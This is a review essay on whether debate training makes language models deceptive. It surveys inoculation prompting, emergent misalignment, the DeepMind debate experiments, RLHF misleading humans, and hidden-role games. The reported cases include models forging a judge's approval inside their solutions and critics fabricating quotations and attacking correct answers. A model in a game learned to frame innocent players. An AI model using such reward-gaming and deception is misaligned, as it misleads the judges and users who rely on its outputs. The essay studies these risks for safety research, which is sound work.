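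Research on inoculation suggests this distinction may matter. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that inoculation works better when the prompt effectively elicits the unwanted trait. In its own experiments, the prompts often failed to do so, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. So one could check how a model responds to the instruction to defend B before any debate training. If it selects favourable quotations, rewarding selective quotation should teach it little about its character. If it never invents evidence, the instruction doesn't explain invented evidence that later wins a debate, and rewarding that invention could still make a dishonest persona more salient.

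The generator and critic format offers less protection, because Bob, the critic, kept attacking correct solutions even when his prompt told him to confirm them. By the logic of inoculation, this is close to the worst case, since the model is rewarded for misleading the judge against an explicit instruction. In another test, Kenton and colleagues prompted Bob to be misaligned and weakened the judge. He invented flaws and arithmetic errors, and training didn't correct him, though this is less worrying by the same logic because the prompt had asked for bad behaviour.

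In the 2018 format, debaters choose their own answers, so training should reinforce fewer lies. But any debater that wins by lying does so without the excuse of having been assigned a false answer to defend.

Developers could tell debaters that bluffing is allowed. That might keep a deceptive persona from appearing outside debates, but it would probably lead to more bluffing within them, which conflicts with debate's purpose of helping a judge find the right answer.

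### When the part comes back

Inoculation can also hide a bad persona without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues built Obvious Lies, a dataset of trivia questions with confident wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it with a prompt that told the model to get trivia wrong and to be truthful and helpful about everything else. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to trivia.

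With the training prompt in place, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned when it had been trained on wrong answers written by another model, and 11.6% when it had written them itself. This is probably the closest experiment to telling a debater to argue for a false answer. The prompt told the model to lie only about trivia, but the bad behaviour spread to other subjects when the prompt was present.

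Some details of the results suggest that debate is less likely to bring out a deceptive persona. A debater learns from its own arguments, and training a model on its own answers roughly halved the effect here. After this training, GPT-4.1 showed no misalignment under two reworded prompts, one of which asked for right answers. Written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from another model's wrong answers, its misalignment rate under the training prompt was 18.4% without reasoning and 3.1% with it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for the false answer, such as that the user wants one.

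Other triggers were harder to predict. The experimenters trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under a prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so in nearly all their answers when given the training prompt. A prompt telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to claim to be Hitler in many cases. Similarly, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, with a related technique, negating the inoculation prompt often still elicited misaligned behaviour.

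GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching seemed fine in ordinary tests, but they gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. If the same holds for debate, the deceptive persona would be most likely to appear in tasks that resemble a debate, such as drafting a legal brief, defending a recommendation or reviewing another model's work. These tasks are common, and the last is what developers want debaters to do.

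*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible remedy, which is to train the model to respond with the inoculation prompt as it does without it. Developers could do this after debate training, but doing it during debate training would interfere with the debating.

### A toy calculation

The strict version of the persona selection model, in which each episode is a piece of evidence, makes it possible to put rough numbers on the disagreement. Suppose there are only two personas, one honest and one deceptive, and the odds start at 1 to 999 against the deceptive one. Suppose also that each false-side argument is 1% more probable coming from the deceptive persona. After *n* such episodes,

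final odds = starting odds × 1.01ⁿ

If each debate multiplies the odds of a deceptive persona by 1.01, a single debate barely changes them, but 1,000 debates multiply them by about 21,000 (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). Odds that started at 1 to 1,000 would then be about 21 to 1 in favour of the deceptive persona.

A skeptic could reply that both personas would argue for B equally well when told to, in which case each episode has a factor of 1 and the odds don't change. Arguing for the truth can also lower the odds. If the model does so in another 1,000 debates, each with a factor of 0.99, the two sets of debates almost cancel out.

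| Training | Final odds for the deceptive persona |
|---|---|
| 1,000 false-side episodes | 21 to 1 |
| The same, but the assigned role explains every argument | 1 to 999 |
| The role explains all but 100 episodes that contain a bluff | 1 to 370 |
| 1,000 false-side and 1,000 honest episodes | 1 to 1,100 |

Skeptics can't fully rely on both the reply that a debater argued for a falsehood because it was assigned to and the reply that its honest debates offset its bluffs. If the assignment explains why it argued for a falsehood, the assignment equally explains why it argued for the truth in the next debate. The honest debates would then not be evidence of honesty, so they would do nothing to offset the bluffs.

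The results depend heavily on how much each argument for the false side favours the deceptive persona, which nobody has measured. If each argument favoured it by 0.5%, the final odds would be about 7 to 1 against the persona. At 2%, they would be about 400,000 to 1 in its favour.

The toy model also counts every episode as new evidence. If the debater defends falsehoods because its prompt tells it to, later examples add little evidence about its character beyond what the first provided. The model also assumes that training reinforces every argument, but a debate reward makes losing arguments less probable, so a lie that fails should make the deceptive persona less likely.

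Perhaps the toy model's most serious omission is context. It has a single set of odds, but real models seem to have different odds for different kinds of prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and examples of a helpful, honest assistant. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. The benign examples counteracted the insecure code in ordinary conversation but largely failed to do so in contexts that resembled coding.

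### How debate differs from these experiments

None of the studies of emergent misalignment, persuasion, role-play or inoculation trained a model on debates. Nearly all of them used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed answers, while debate training reinforces whichever of the model's own arguments win. Debate training could be less likely to bring out a deceptive persona, because a model's own arguments are less foreign to it, which helped in the Obvious Lies experiment. But it could also be more likely to, because reinforcement learning can find and strengthen a style of deception that no experimenter thought to write down.

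Arguing for an assigned side is also less wicked than writing insecure code or giving wrong medical advice, which could hurt the person who asked for help. The debater misleads a judge who knows that one of the two debaters has to be wrong, and the question may be something like why a fictional family is travelling through space. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well for behaviour that a model already strongly associates with bad characters. The worst relapse in their experiments involved Hitler, and the Obvious Lies data produced a much milder one. Plenty of respectable people argue for assigned positions, including barristers and school debaters, so a model should have learned only a weak association between doing so and being a liar. It has presumably learned a much stronger association between fabricating evidence and being a liar, so the effect on its character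 may depend mainly on how often fabrication wins debates.

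## What debate training runs have rewarded

Several groups have trained models on debates and described what the debaters learned to do. Some of the learned behavior that earned reward was dishonest. Most of these groups also trained a comparison model with the same judge but no opponent, so their results provide evidence about how much debate adds to deceptive ability.

### Two cases for the same answer

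In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that a judge can become more accurate as training makes debaters more skilful, a gain that the earlier *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* had not found. Their debater was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts because the ordinary version sided with a lone persuader 72% of the time.

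Arnesen and colleagues had the model write two alternative speeches in defence of the same answer each time it had to speak. They continued the debate from each speech, recorded the judge's final confidence, and trained the model towards the speech that did better. This taught the model which case for a given answer the judge would find more convincing, but not to prefer true answers to false ones. Over two rounds of training, they collected about 15,000 pairs of speeches, and in half of the pairs both speeches defended the wrong answer.

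After training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. When it debated a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than before training. One copy was assigned the right answer and the other the wrong one, so the copy defending the wrong answer won 4 points less often. Training had therefore helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

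If a model loses more often after training when it defends falsehoods, that is good news for debate as a way of finding the truth, but it doesn't show that the model became worse at lying. The win rate depends on the skill of both debaters, so the model could get much better at defending falsehoods and still lose more often because its opponent improved even more. That improvement could matter outside debate, since most people who talk to a chatbot don't have a trained opponent to challenge its claims.

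Arnesen and colleagues also trained the same kind of model as a "consultant", which argues for an assigned answer with nobody to oppose it. The answer is right half the time. The judge sided with the consultant in 36% of cases before this training and 50% after it, but became no more accurate. Those figures are enough to work out what happened to its false arguments. If the judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong, then

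win rate = (*a* + *b*)/2

accuracy = (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2

If the win rate rises by 14 points and accuracy stays the same, *a* and *b* must both have risen by 14 points. At the judge's average accuracy with consultants, 68%, the consultant went from winning about 18% of the cases in which it was wrong to about 32%. Training without an opponent therefore helped false arguments succeed as much as it helped true ones.

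Training also changed how much the two models quoted from the story. The debater ended up quoting 96% more words than it had at the start. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this varied so much that the trend was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, its assessments of their relative strength had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

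Arnesen and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters learn more useful ways of arguing. That seems right for the debater with the correct answer. It is less reassuring for the debater with the wrong answer, because a way of defending falsehoods that works on several judges is more dangerous than one that works on a single judge.

The opponent's rebuttals seem to have improved judges' accuracy very little. Judges were right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when they read side by side the speeches of two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. They were as accurate in one-turn debates, which allow no replies, as in two-turn debates. In this experiment the honest debater seems to have won mainly because it had better evidence to quote, whereas Irving and colleagues expected lying to lose because an opponent would expose the lie.

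### Critics that changed their story

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026) that used the generator and critic format on competition maths problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

The proposed solutions became more accurate on problems the model hadn't trained on, ending up between those of a model trained on the judge's verdict alone and those of a model trained with the answer key. But the judge became less reliable. In the longer version of the game, its verdicts got much worse after about 50 training steps, mostly because it had begun to reject correct solutions. Critics had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, whether or not they had found a mistake.

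In that longer version, the critic speaks twice and has the last word. It learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its final turn, when the generator could no longer answer. An honest critic might change its mind occasionally, but not routinely. This is good evidence that training can find and reinforce a misleading tactic. A developer who tracked only solution accuracy would have missed this tactic, because accuracy kept rising.

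The experiment was small, and the plotted runs used a single random seed. The researchers had also put more work into the debate prompts than into the comparison model's prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or word fragments). A stronger judge slowed the critics' exploitation but did not prevent it.

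### The Google DeepMind experiment

In the largest of these experiments, from August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, didn't change during training and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might pass the older one that supervises it.

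They trained the model in three ways, and these were the best accuracies it reached on held-out problems:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of what the model lost by learning from a judge instead of an answer key, since (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) is 0.45. The gain is only two points, and the answer-key figure comes from one run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

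Accuracy stayed near its peak when the model trained with a critic, but without an opponent it fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so avoiding the later decline matters more than a two-point difference at the peak.

To measure how far the judge had been fooled, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

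MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the solutions that the judge rightly accepted and rightly rejected, while FP and FN count those it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0. MCC is a better measure than accuracy because if 73% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything will be right about 73% of the time, but its MCC will be close to 0. The judge's MCC fell steadily without an opponent but held up for much longer with a critic.

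### Inventing an approving judge

The model trained without an opponent learned to win by writing comments into its solutions as though they came from the judge, or from Bob, the critic it had been told to expect. After 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation, and after 60% nearly all did. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

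One solution that Kenton and colleagues print shows how this worked. In the problem, a boss adds letters numbered 1 to 9, in order, to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch.

Alice reasons that each of letters 1 to 7 either has or hasn't been typed, and that letter 9 will come next, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. She then writes remarks for Bob and the judge. In them, Bob can't find any flaws, and the judge praises her logic, calls it an "easy win", and repeats that the answer is 128. The actual judge accepts her solution.

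If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 might already have been typed, or it might arrive at any of *k* + 1 points in the afternoon. That makes *k* + 2 possibilities for each set of remaining letters, and adding these up over all 128 sets gives the correct answer, 704. A critic could have explained the mistake in a sentence, but there was no real Bob in the transcript, only one that Alice had made up.

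Alice may well have believed that the answer was 128, so this isn't clearly a lie about the maths. The approving remarks are more clearly deceptive, because no critic had checked anything. No prompt asked for these remarks, and they became almost universal because they were associated with high reward.

Kenton and colleagues found none of this impersonation late in debate training, though Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. They tried two other remedies that need no opponent. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up the exploitation. When Alice had to number her steps, the exploitation peaked lower and declined quickly.

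### From conceding to nitpicking

Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. A concession usually earns him almost no reward, while an objection that sways just one of the judge's eight votes earns him 0.125.

Kenton and colleagues collected their data in a way that strengthened this pressure. To train Bob, they fixed one of Alice's solutions, sampled several critiques of it, and sent each to the judge. If the solution is wrong, the critique that explains the mistake most clearly should score highest. If it is right, every critique either attacks a correct answer or concedes, and the one that misleads the judge most often scores highest. Since Alice is usually right, most of Bob's training rewards misleading the judge.

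Bob's default prompt called him an "Honest Broker" with a primary duty to the truth and told him to confirm correct solutions. A second prompt asked for the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both. He either pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles won a few votes but seldom a majority.

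The printed debates include both valid and invalid objections. In one, Alice based her answer on a value that the quantities in the problem could never reach. Bob explained this in fewer than 100 words and the judge ruled against her, which is how debate is supposed to work. In another, Alice correctly found that x could be 64 or 1/4. Bob claimed she had made an "outcome-changing error" in handling a first term of zero, but she had handled it correctly, and the judge rejected his objection. The transcript doesn't include Bob's private reasoning, so we can't tell whether he was lying, bluffing or confused.

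It took some effort to produce this relatively tame critic. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques that ran over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Even with the 150-word limit, Bob became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language. Although they are otherwise optimistic about debate, they think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

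### Fabricated quotations

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge. They turned off its reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem for itself. Each version of the training now rewarded cruder behaviour:

| Format | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent | Impersonates the judge and writes remarks such as "The judge is convinced" | None |
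| One critique | Much as with the stronger judge | Routinely makes up quotations from Alice and claims that she misread the problem |
| Critique and reply | Answers in capitals and accuses Bob | Much as with one critique |

The made-up quotations are the best support for the counter-view in these experiments. Bob misquoted Alice's solution even though it was in his prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept clear evidence in the conversation as a sign that a model knows a claim is false, and by that standard a false quotation from a text in the prompt is a good candidate for a knowing falsehood. Bob did this routinely, which is harder to explain as carelessness than an occasional misquotation would be, and the judge was easily swayed. His instructions didn't excuse it, as an inoculation prompt would, because they told him that misleading the judge would be a failure of his role.

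But the judge's verdicts and Alice's accuracy still held up worst with no opponent, better with a critique from Bob, and best when Alice could also reply. With a reply, even the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge had with a single critique. Alice could still produce good solutions when Bob was dishonest, as Wells and colleagues also found. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement a tentative positive sign for debate, but admit that neither Bob's critiques nor Alice's replies were what they had hoped for.

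### When the instruction was to deceive

Reward also overrode instructions in the other direction. Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to solve each problem in private, plant a subtle mistake that changed the answer, and present the result convincingly enough for the judge to accept it. At first she complied, though clumsily. In one solution, she ruled out every case she tried and then gave an answer anyway. Sometimes she wrote that she was supposed to be wrong.

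Later in training, the model ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly. Its peak accuracy was about the same as with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a correct solution was an easier way to win than a well-disguised mistake.

This is encouraging because reward from a judge made a model more truthful. But the effect wasn't specific to debate, since the model without an opponent also learned to disregard the prompt. It did so after about 20% of the training, then began to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues also describe a prompt as a relatively mild test. A model that had acquired a deceptive aim through training might not lose it so easily.

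The same reward taught Bob to ignore a request for honesty and Alice to ignore a request for deception. Each model learned to do whatever won votes in its role. Alice could choose her answer, so she could usually win by telling the truth, but Bob couldn't do so when her answer was right.

### Compared with a model that has no opponent

Both sides of the dispute can cite the DeepMind results. Opponents of debate can say that the critic learned to bluff and was rewarded for it. Those who doubt that debate adds deceptive ability can reply that the same model, trained with the same judge but no critic, learned to forge the judge's approval in nearly every solution it wrote.

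One way to compare the two is to count how much of the training can earn reward only through a judge's mistake. Suppose Alice is right with probability *p*. Without an opponent, she needs the judge to be mistaken whenever she is wrong, which is 1 − *p* of the time. In a debate with one critique, about half the training attempts are Alice's and half are Bob's. She needs a mistaken judge when she is wrong and he needs one when she is right, so the share is

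½(1 − *p*) + ½*p* = ½

In debate, the share is always half, however accurate Alice becomes, because one of the two players must be on the wrong side. Without an opponent, it is about 27% at the accuracies in this experiment and shrinks towards zero as the model improves. By this measure, debate gives a model considerably more practice at misleading judges, and the gap grows as the model becomes more capable.

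How often the practice pays is a separate matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a judge falls for 60% of wrong solutions when nobody criticises them, and that in debates the player on the wrong side wins 20% of the votes. The judge's mistakes would then supply reward in 16% of attempts without an opponent (0.27 × 0.6) and 10% with one (0.5 × 0.2). If the player on the wrong side won 40% of the votes, debate's figure would be 20%, and debate would be the worse of the two. The skeptical reply therefore depends on the judge staying hard to fool during debates, which the weakened judge did not. (Not all of this reward would reinforce deception, since a player on the wrong side may sincerely believe it is right.)

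The experiment by Arnesen and colleagues is a cleaner comparison in one respect, because the debater and the consultant both spent half their training defending wrong answers and differed only in whether they faced an opponent. The consultant ended up more repetitive and less reliant on evidence. When sides are assigned, then, the skeptics seem to be right that removing the opponent makes things worse, but only if developers would otherwise train a model to argue for wrong answers, which few would do except as an experiment.

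The dishonesty also appears in different places. Without an opponent, the forged approval is in the solution itself, which users would receive, whereas with debate most of the dishonesty is in Bob's critiques, which users would never see. It is unclear which changes the model's character more. Kenton and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which exploiting a reward led to emergent misalignment, and that risk would also apply to the model trained without an opponent.

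### Human judges

Skeptics used to cite a different result as evidence that ordinary training rewards deception. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from a reward that imitates people's judgements. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They then paid people to check the results, allowing 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program.

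Training made people more likely to approve the models' output but barely made it more correct. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and 14 for programs. When the reward was built for the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% before training to 65% after. The question-answering model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model wrote code that passed the simple tests people tend to try but failed harder ones.

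Later work has cast doubt on this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the model saw only about the first tenth of a typical story, so it often couldn't have known the answer. The reward model, which stood in for the human judges, didn't see the story at all. Under those conditions, the model could learn little besides inventing evidence.

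When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the reading experiments with full stories and a newer model, reward and correctness rose together. They didn't repeat the tests with people. Wen has replied that cutting off long texts is common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model was meant to imitate people who don't have time to read it.

The original finding still shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has access to the truth, a situation that may become more common as models take on harder questions. But the finding is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The skeptics have better evidence in the DeepMind model, which trained without an opponent and with a judge that could read everything it needed.

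### Critics that nobody trained

Besides using debate or a lone model, developers could let a critic speak to the judge without rewarding the critic for winning. If that worked as well as debate, they could get the benefit of criticism without rewarding a model for bluffing.

The research group Arcadia Alignment has tested something close to this, using selection in place of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model scored the resulting debates. The researchers then asked which solution a debater would submit if it could draw several at random and keep the one that scored best. If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom out of *N*, the chance that it is the best of *n* draws is

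P = (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

If there are 50 solutions, the one the judge rates highest has a 2% chance of being drawn in one draw and an 18% chance of being drawn at least once in ten. Drawing more solutions therefore imitates stronger training, and the researchers could apply this imitated training to the solver and the critic separately.

On coding problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered solution accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Also choosing the most damaging critiques made essentially no further difference to accuracy on coding problems, visual puzzles, or formal proofs.

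*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without any training. On code and logic tasks, a single independent critique gave the judge most of the benefit of a full debate. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which was true for three of the five pairs of models. In the other two pairs, debate had no effect, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had seen a critique.

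If these results carry over to training, then rewarding the critic adds risk for little benefit, and the skeptics' comparison with a lone model favors debate too much. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn did no better than having no critic, and they concluded that training Bob alongside Alice was essential. Those runs were brief, and Kenton and colleagues give few details. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main analysis and considers its result inconclusive. Its method also can't reveal tricks that a solver would learn over thousands of problems, which are the tricks a fixed critic would be least prepared for. This disagreement seems more important than the one about whether debate beats a lone model, because it determines whether developers have to reward the critic.

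### Inside and outside the game

All these experiments measured behaviour within the game: who won, whether the judge was right, and whether the solutions were correct. None reports giving its trained debaters an honesty test such as MASK, or checking whether they misled users who asked ordinary questions. Kenton and colleagues list the effect of debate on deception and scheming as future work, and Wells and colleagues also put off measuring honesty. The made-up quotations show that training can reward a model for saying something it knows is false, but not that the model would make up quotations when asked to summarise a document.

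The closest evidence on how far such habits spread is a side experiment in which Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems. The model that learned from the answer key then did noticeably worse on new problems. The model that learned from the judge, with no opponent, lost much less of its ability to win the judge's approval on new problems. They conclude that convincing and exploiting a judge generalises more easily than solving maths correctly, possibly because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. They warn that even a few exploitable problems could therefore have a disproportionate effect. The new problems were still maths problems with the same judge, so for these habits to spread to conversations that nobody is scoring would be a much larger step.

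## Whether training creates deceptive skill or makes existing skill easier to reach

Debate training made critics fabricate quotations that a weak judge believed. The model may already have been able to do this but rarely did it, in which case skeptics can say that training only uncovered an existing skill. Researchers have argued about a similar question in mathematical reasoning since 2025. Their way of measuring it is useful here, but nearly all of their evidence is about correct answers and may not apply to deception.

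### Success within k samples

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems with answers that a program can check. They used a measure called pass@k. The model attempts a problem *k* times, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

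pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

When *k* is 1, this is ordinary accuracy. When *k* is large, it shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

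Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, let a model solve more problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reinforcement learning in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Its single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

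Some of the replies come from work on agents, which search for information or use tools over several steps. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent did better in two attempts than the original model did in sixteen. That is a large improvement, but sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether the original model would have caught up with more attempts.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a trained model and the original 64 attempts at questions that need two searches in sequence, such as the nationality of a film's director. The trained model answered 81 of 100 questions and the original answered 77. On a single attempt, the original was slightly ahead. This is the reverse of the pattern in maths, where the trained model leads on a single attempt and the original leads on many.

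This gain is uncertain. The trained model solved five questions that the original did not, and missed one that the original solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A model that solves a question 1% of the time also has a 53% chance of failing in all 64 attempts, so the original may be able to solve some of the five, but only rarely.

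Zhai and colleagues say that training expanded what the agent can do, and also that it worked by shifting probability towards strategies the agent already had. Both claims can be true, because whether a model already has an ability depends on how many attempts you allow. A language model gives nearly any sequence of words some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write almost any lie that works. Yue and colleagues similarly concede that, on their own measure, even picking words at random would produce a correct solution if *k*, the number of attempts, were astronomically large.

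### One lie in a hundred, one lie in a million

Suppose that developers tell a model to defend a wrong answer before it has had any debate training, and that one attempt in a hundred convinces the judge. A hundred attempts will then include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The chances are very different for rarer lies:

| Attempts that convince the judge | Chance of a success in 1 attempt | In 100 | In 10,000 |
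|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

If one in a hundred of a model's attempts to deceive works before training, the skill is already available to anyone willing to make a hundred attempts, and training mainly reduces the number of attempts needed. But if the model produces a successful lie only once in a million attempts, even 10,000 attempts will almost certainly fail. Training that makes such a lie common has, for practical purposes, created a skill, even though the original model had some chance of producing the lie.

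But training can reinforce only what the model says, so it also has trouble finding a one-in-a-million lie. It is more likely to get there in steps. For example, a liar who has to give ten plausible answers in a row, with a 25% chance of managing each one, has about a one-in-a-million chance (0.25¹⁰) of managing all ten. If training raises the chance for each answer to 80%, about three times what it was, the chance of managing all ten rises to 11%.

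This works only if the reward gives credit for partial progress. A maths answer key usually gives none, because an answer is either right or wrong, but a debate judge often does. A lie that sways two votes out of eight gets a higher reward than a lie that sways one, and some experiments reward every change in the judge's confidence. Debate training might therefore get further beyond the original model's usual behaviour than the maths results suggest, though this is speculative and a noisy judge could cancel the advantage.

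Random errors by the judge also make it harder to apply pass@k to lies. If a judge accepts 1% of false arguments at random, a hundred attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time, however bad the debater is. An experimenter would have to show each winning lie to the judge again to find out whether it was persuasive.

### A deployed model answers once

Training can matter a lot even if it only makes existing deceptive skill easier to reach. Pass@k gives credit if any of k attempts succeeds, but a chatbot can't try a hundred versions of a lie on the same person and keep the one that works, because the failures would make that person suspicious. It may also be unable to predict which version will work.

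The risk from a deployed model depends on how often a single attempt at deception succeeds (pass@1), which is the quantity that reinforcement learning improves most reliably. Suppose training raises this rate from 1% to 50%. If the model tells one lie in each of a million conversations, the number of successful deceptions rises from 10,000 to 500,000, even though the original model already had a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

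The skeptical argument is stronger when the concern is that people will misuse a debate-trained model. A fraudster can already generate a hundred emails with an ordinary model, test them on another model that stands in for the victim, and send the best one. Training would save the fraudster time and money, but it might not make anything new possible.

If deception follows the pattern that Yue and colleagues found in maths, training would also reduce the variety of a model's lies. This could help developers a little, since a model that keeps using the same few tricks should be easier to catch.

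### Practice on the hidden side

The closest evidence about deceptive skill comes from hidden-role party games like Mafia. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on three such games and tested it on those and three others. The rules of each game decide who wins, so the model had no judge to fool. But the hidden players usually win by misleading the majority, who are trying to identify them.

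The model began by imitating winning turns from stronger models, and then learned by reinforcement from wins and losses against Google's Gemma-3-27B. He and colleagues also tested it against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played. These are its win rates across the six games:

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
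| Hidden, against the unseen model | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Majority, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against the unseen model | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement made the model much better at deceiving Gemma but no better at deceiving the unseen model. Each figure comes from 360 games, so chance could hide a gain of a few points but is unlikely to hide one of 22. The majority side improved by 16 points against the unseen model, so that model wasn't simply too strong for training to help. He and colleagues infer that the deception adapted to the opponent used in training, which seems right.

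Imitation did help the hidden side against the unseen model. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can gain abilities by imitating a stronger one. The improvement could also have come from more coherent speeches, since imitation cut the model's incoherent speeches from 17% to 5%, and a player who makes no sense is easy to suspect.

One of the games, Chameleon, illustrates how a trick can be fitted to an opponent. Every player except the Chameleon knows a secret word, and each gives a one-word clue. In one game, the trained model was the Chameleon and repeated another player's clue, "wool". It then repeated, almost word for word, an accusation that others had made against Laura, whose clue was "south", and everybody voted for her. Copying like this should work well only on players who don't notice it. Hidden players copied opponents in 2% of their speeches after imitation training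 and 45% after 120 updates of reinforcement learning, but only 3% after 240.

The model also changed how it lied. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the speeches without knowing which version of the model had made them. After imitation, hidden players accused someone they knew was innocent in 22% of their speeches, rising to 34% after 180 updates and 40% after 240. Meanwhile, knowingly false statements about the game fell from 13% to 7%, excluding one game in which hidden players routinely copy other players' descriptions of a secret word. The model seems to have moved towards lies that are harder to disprove, since other players can check a false claim about an earlier vote more easily than they can disprove a suspicion.

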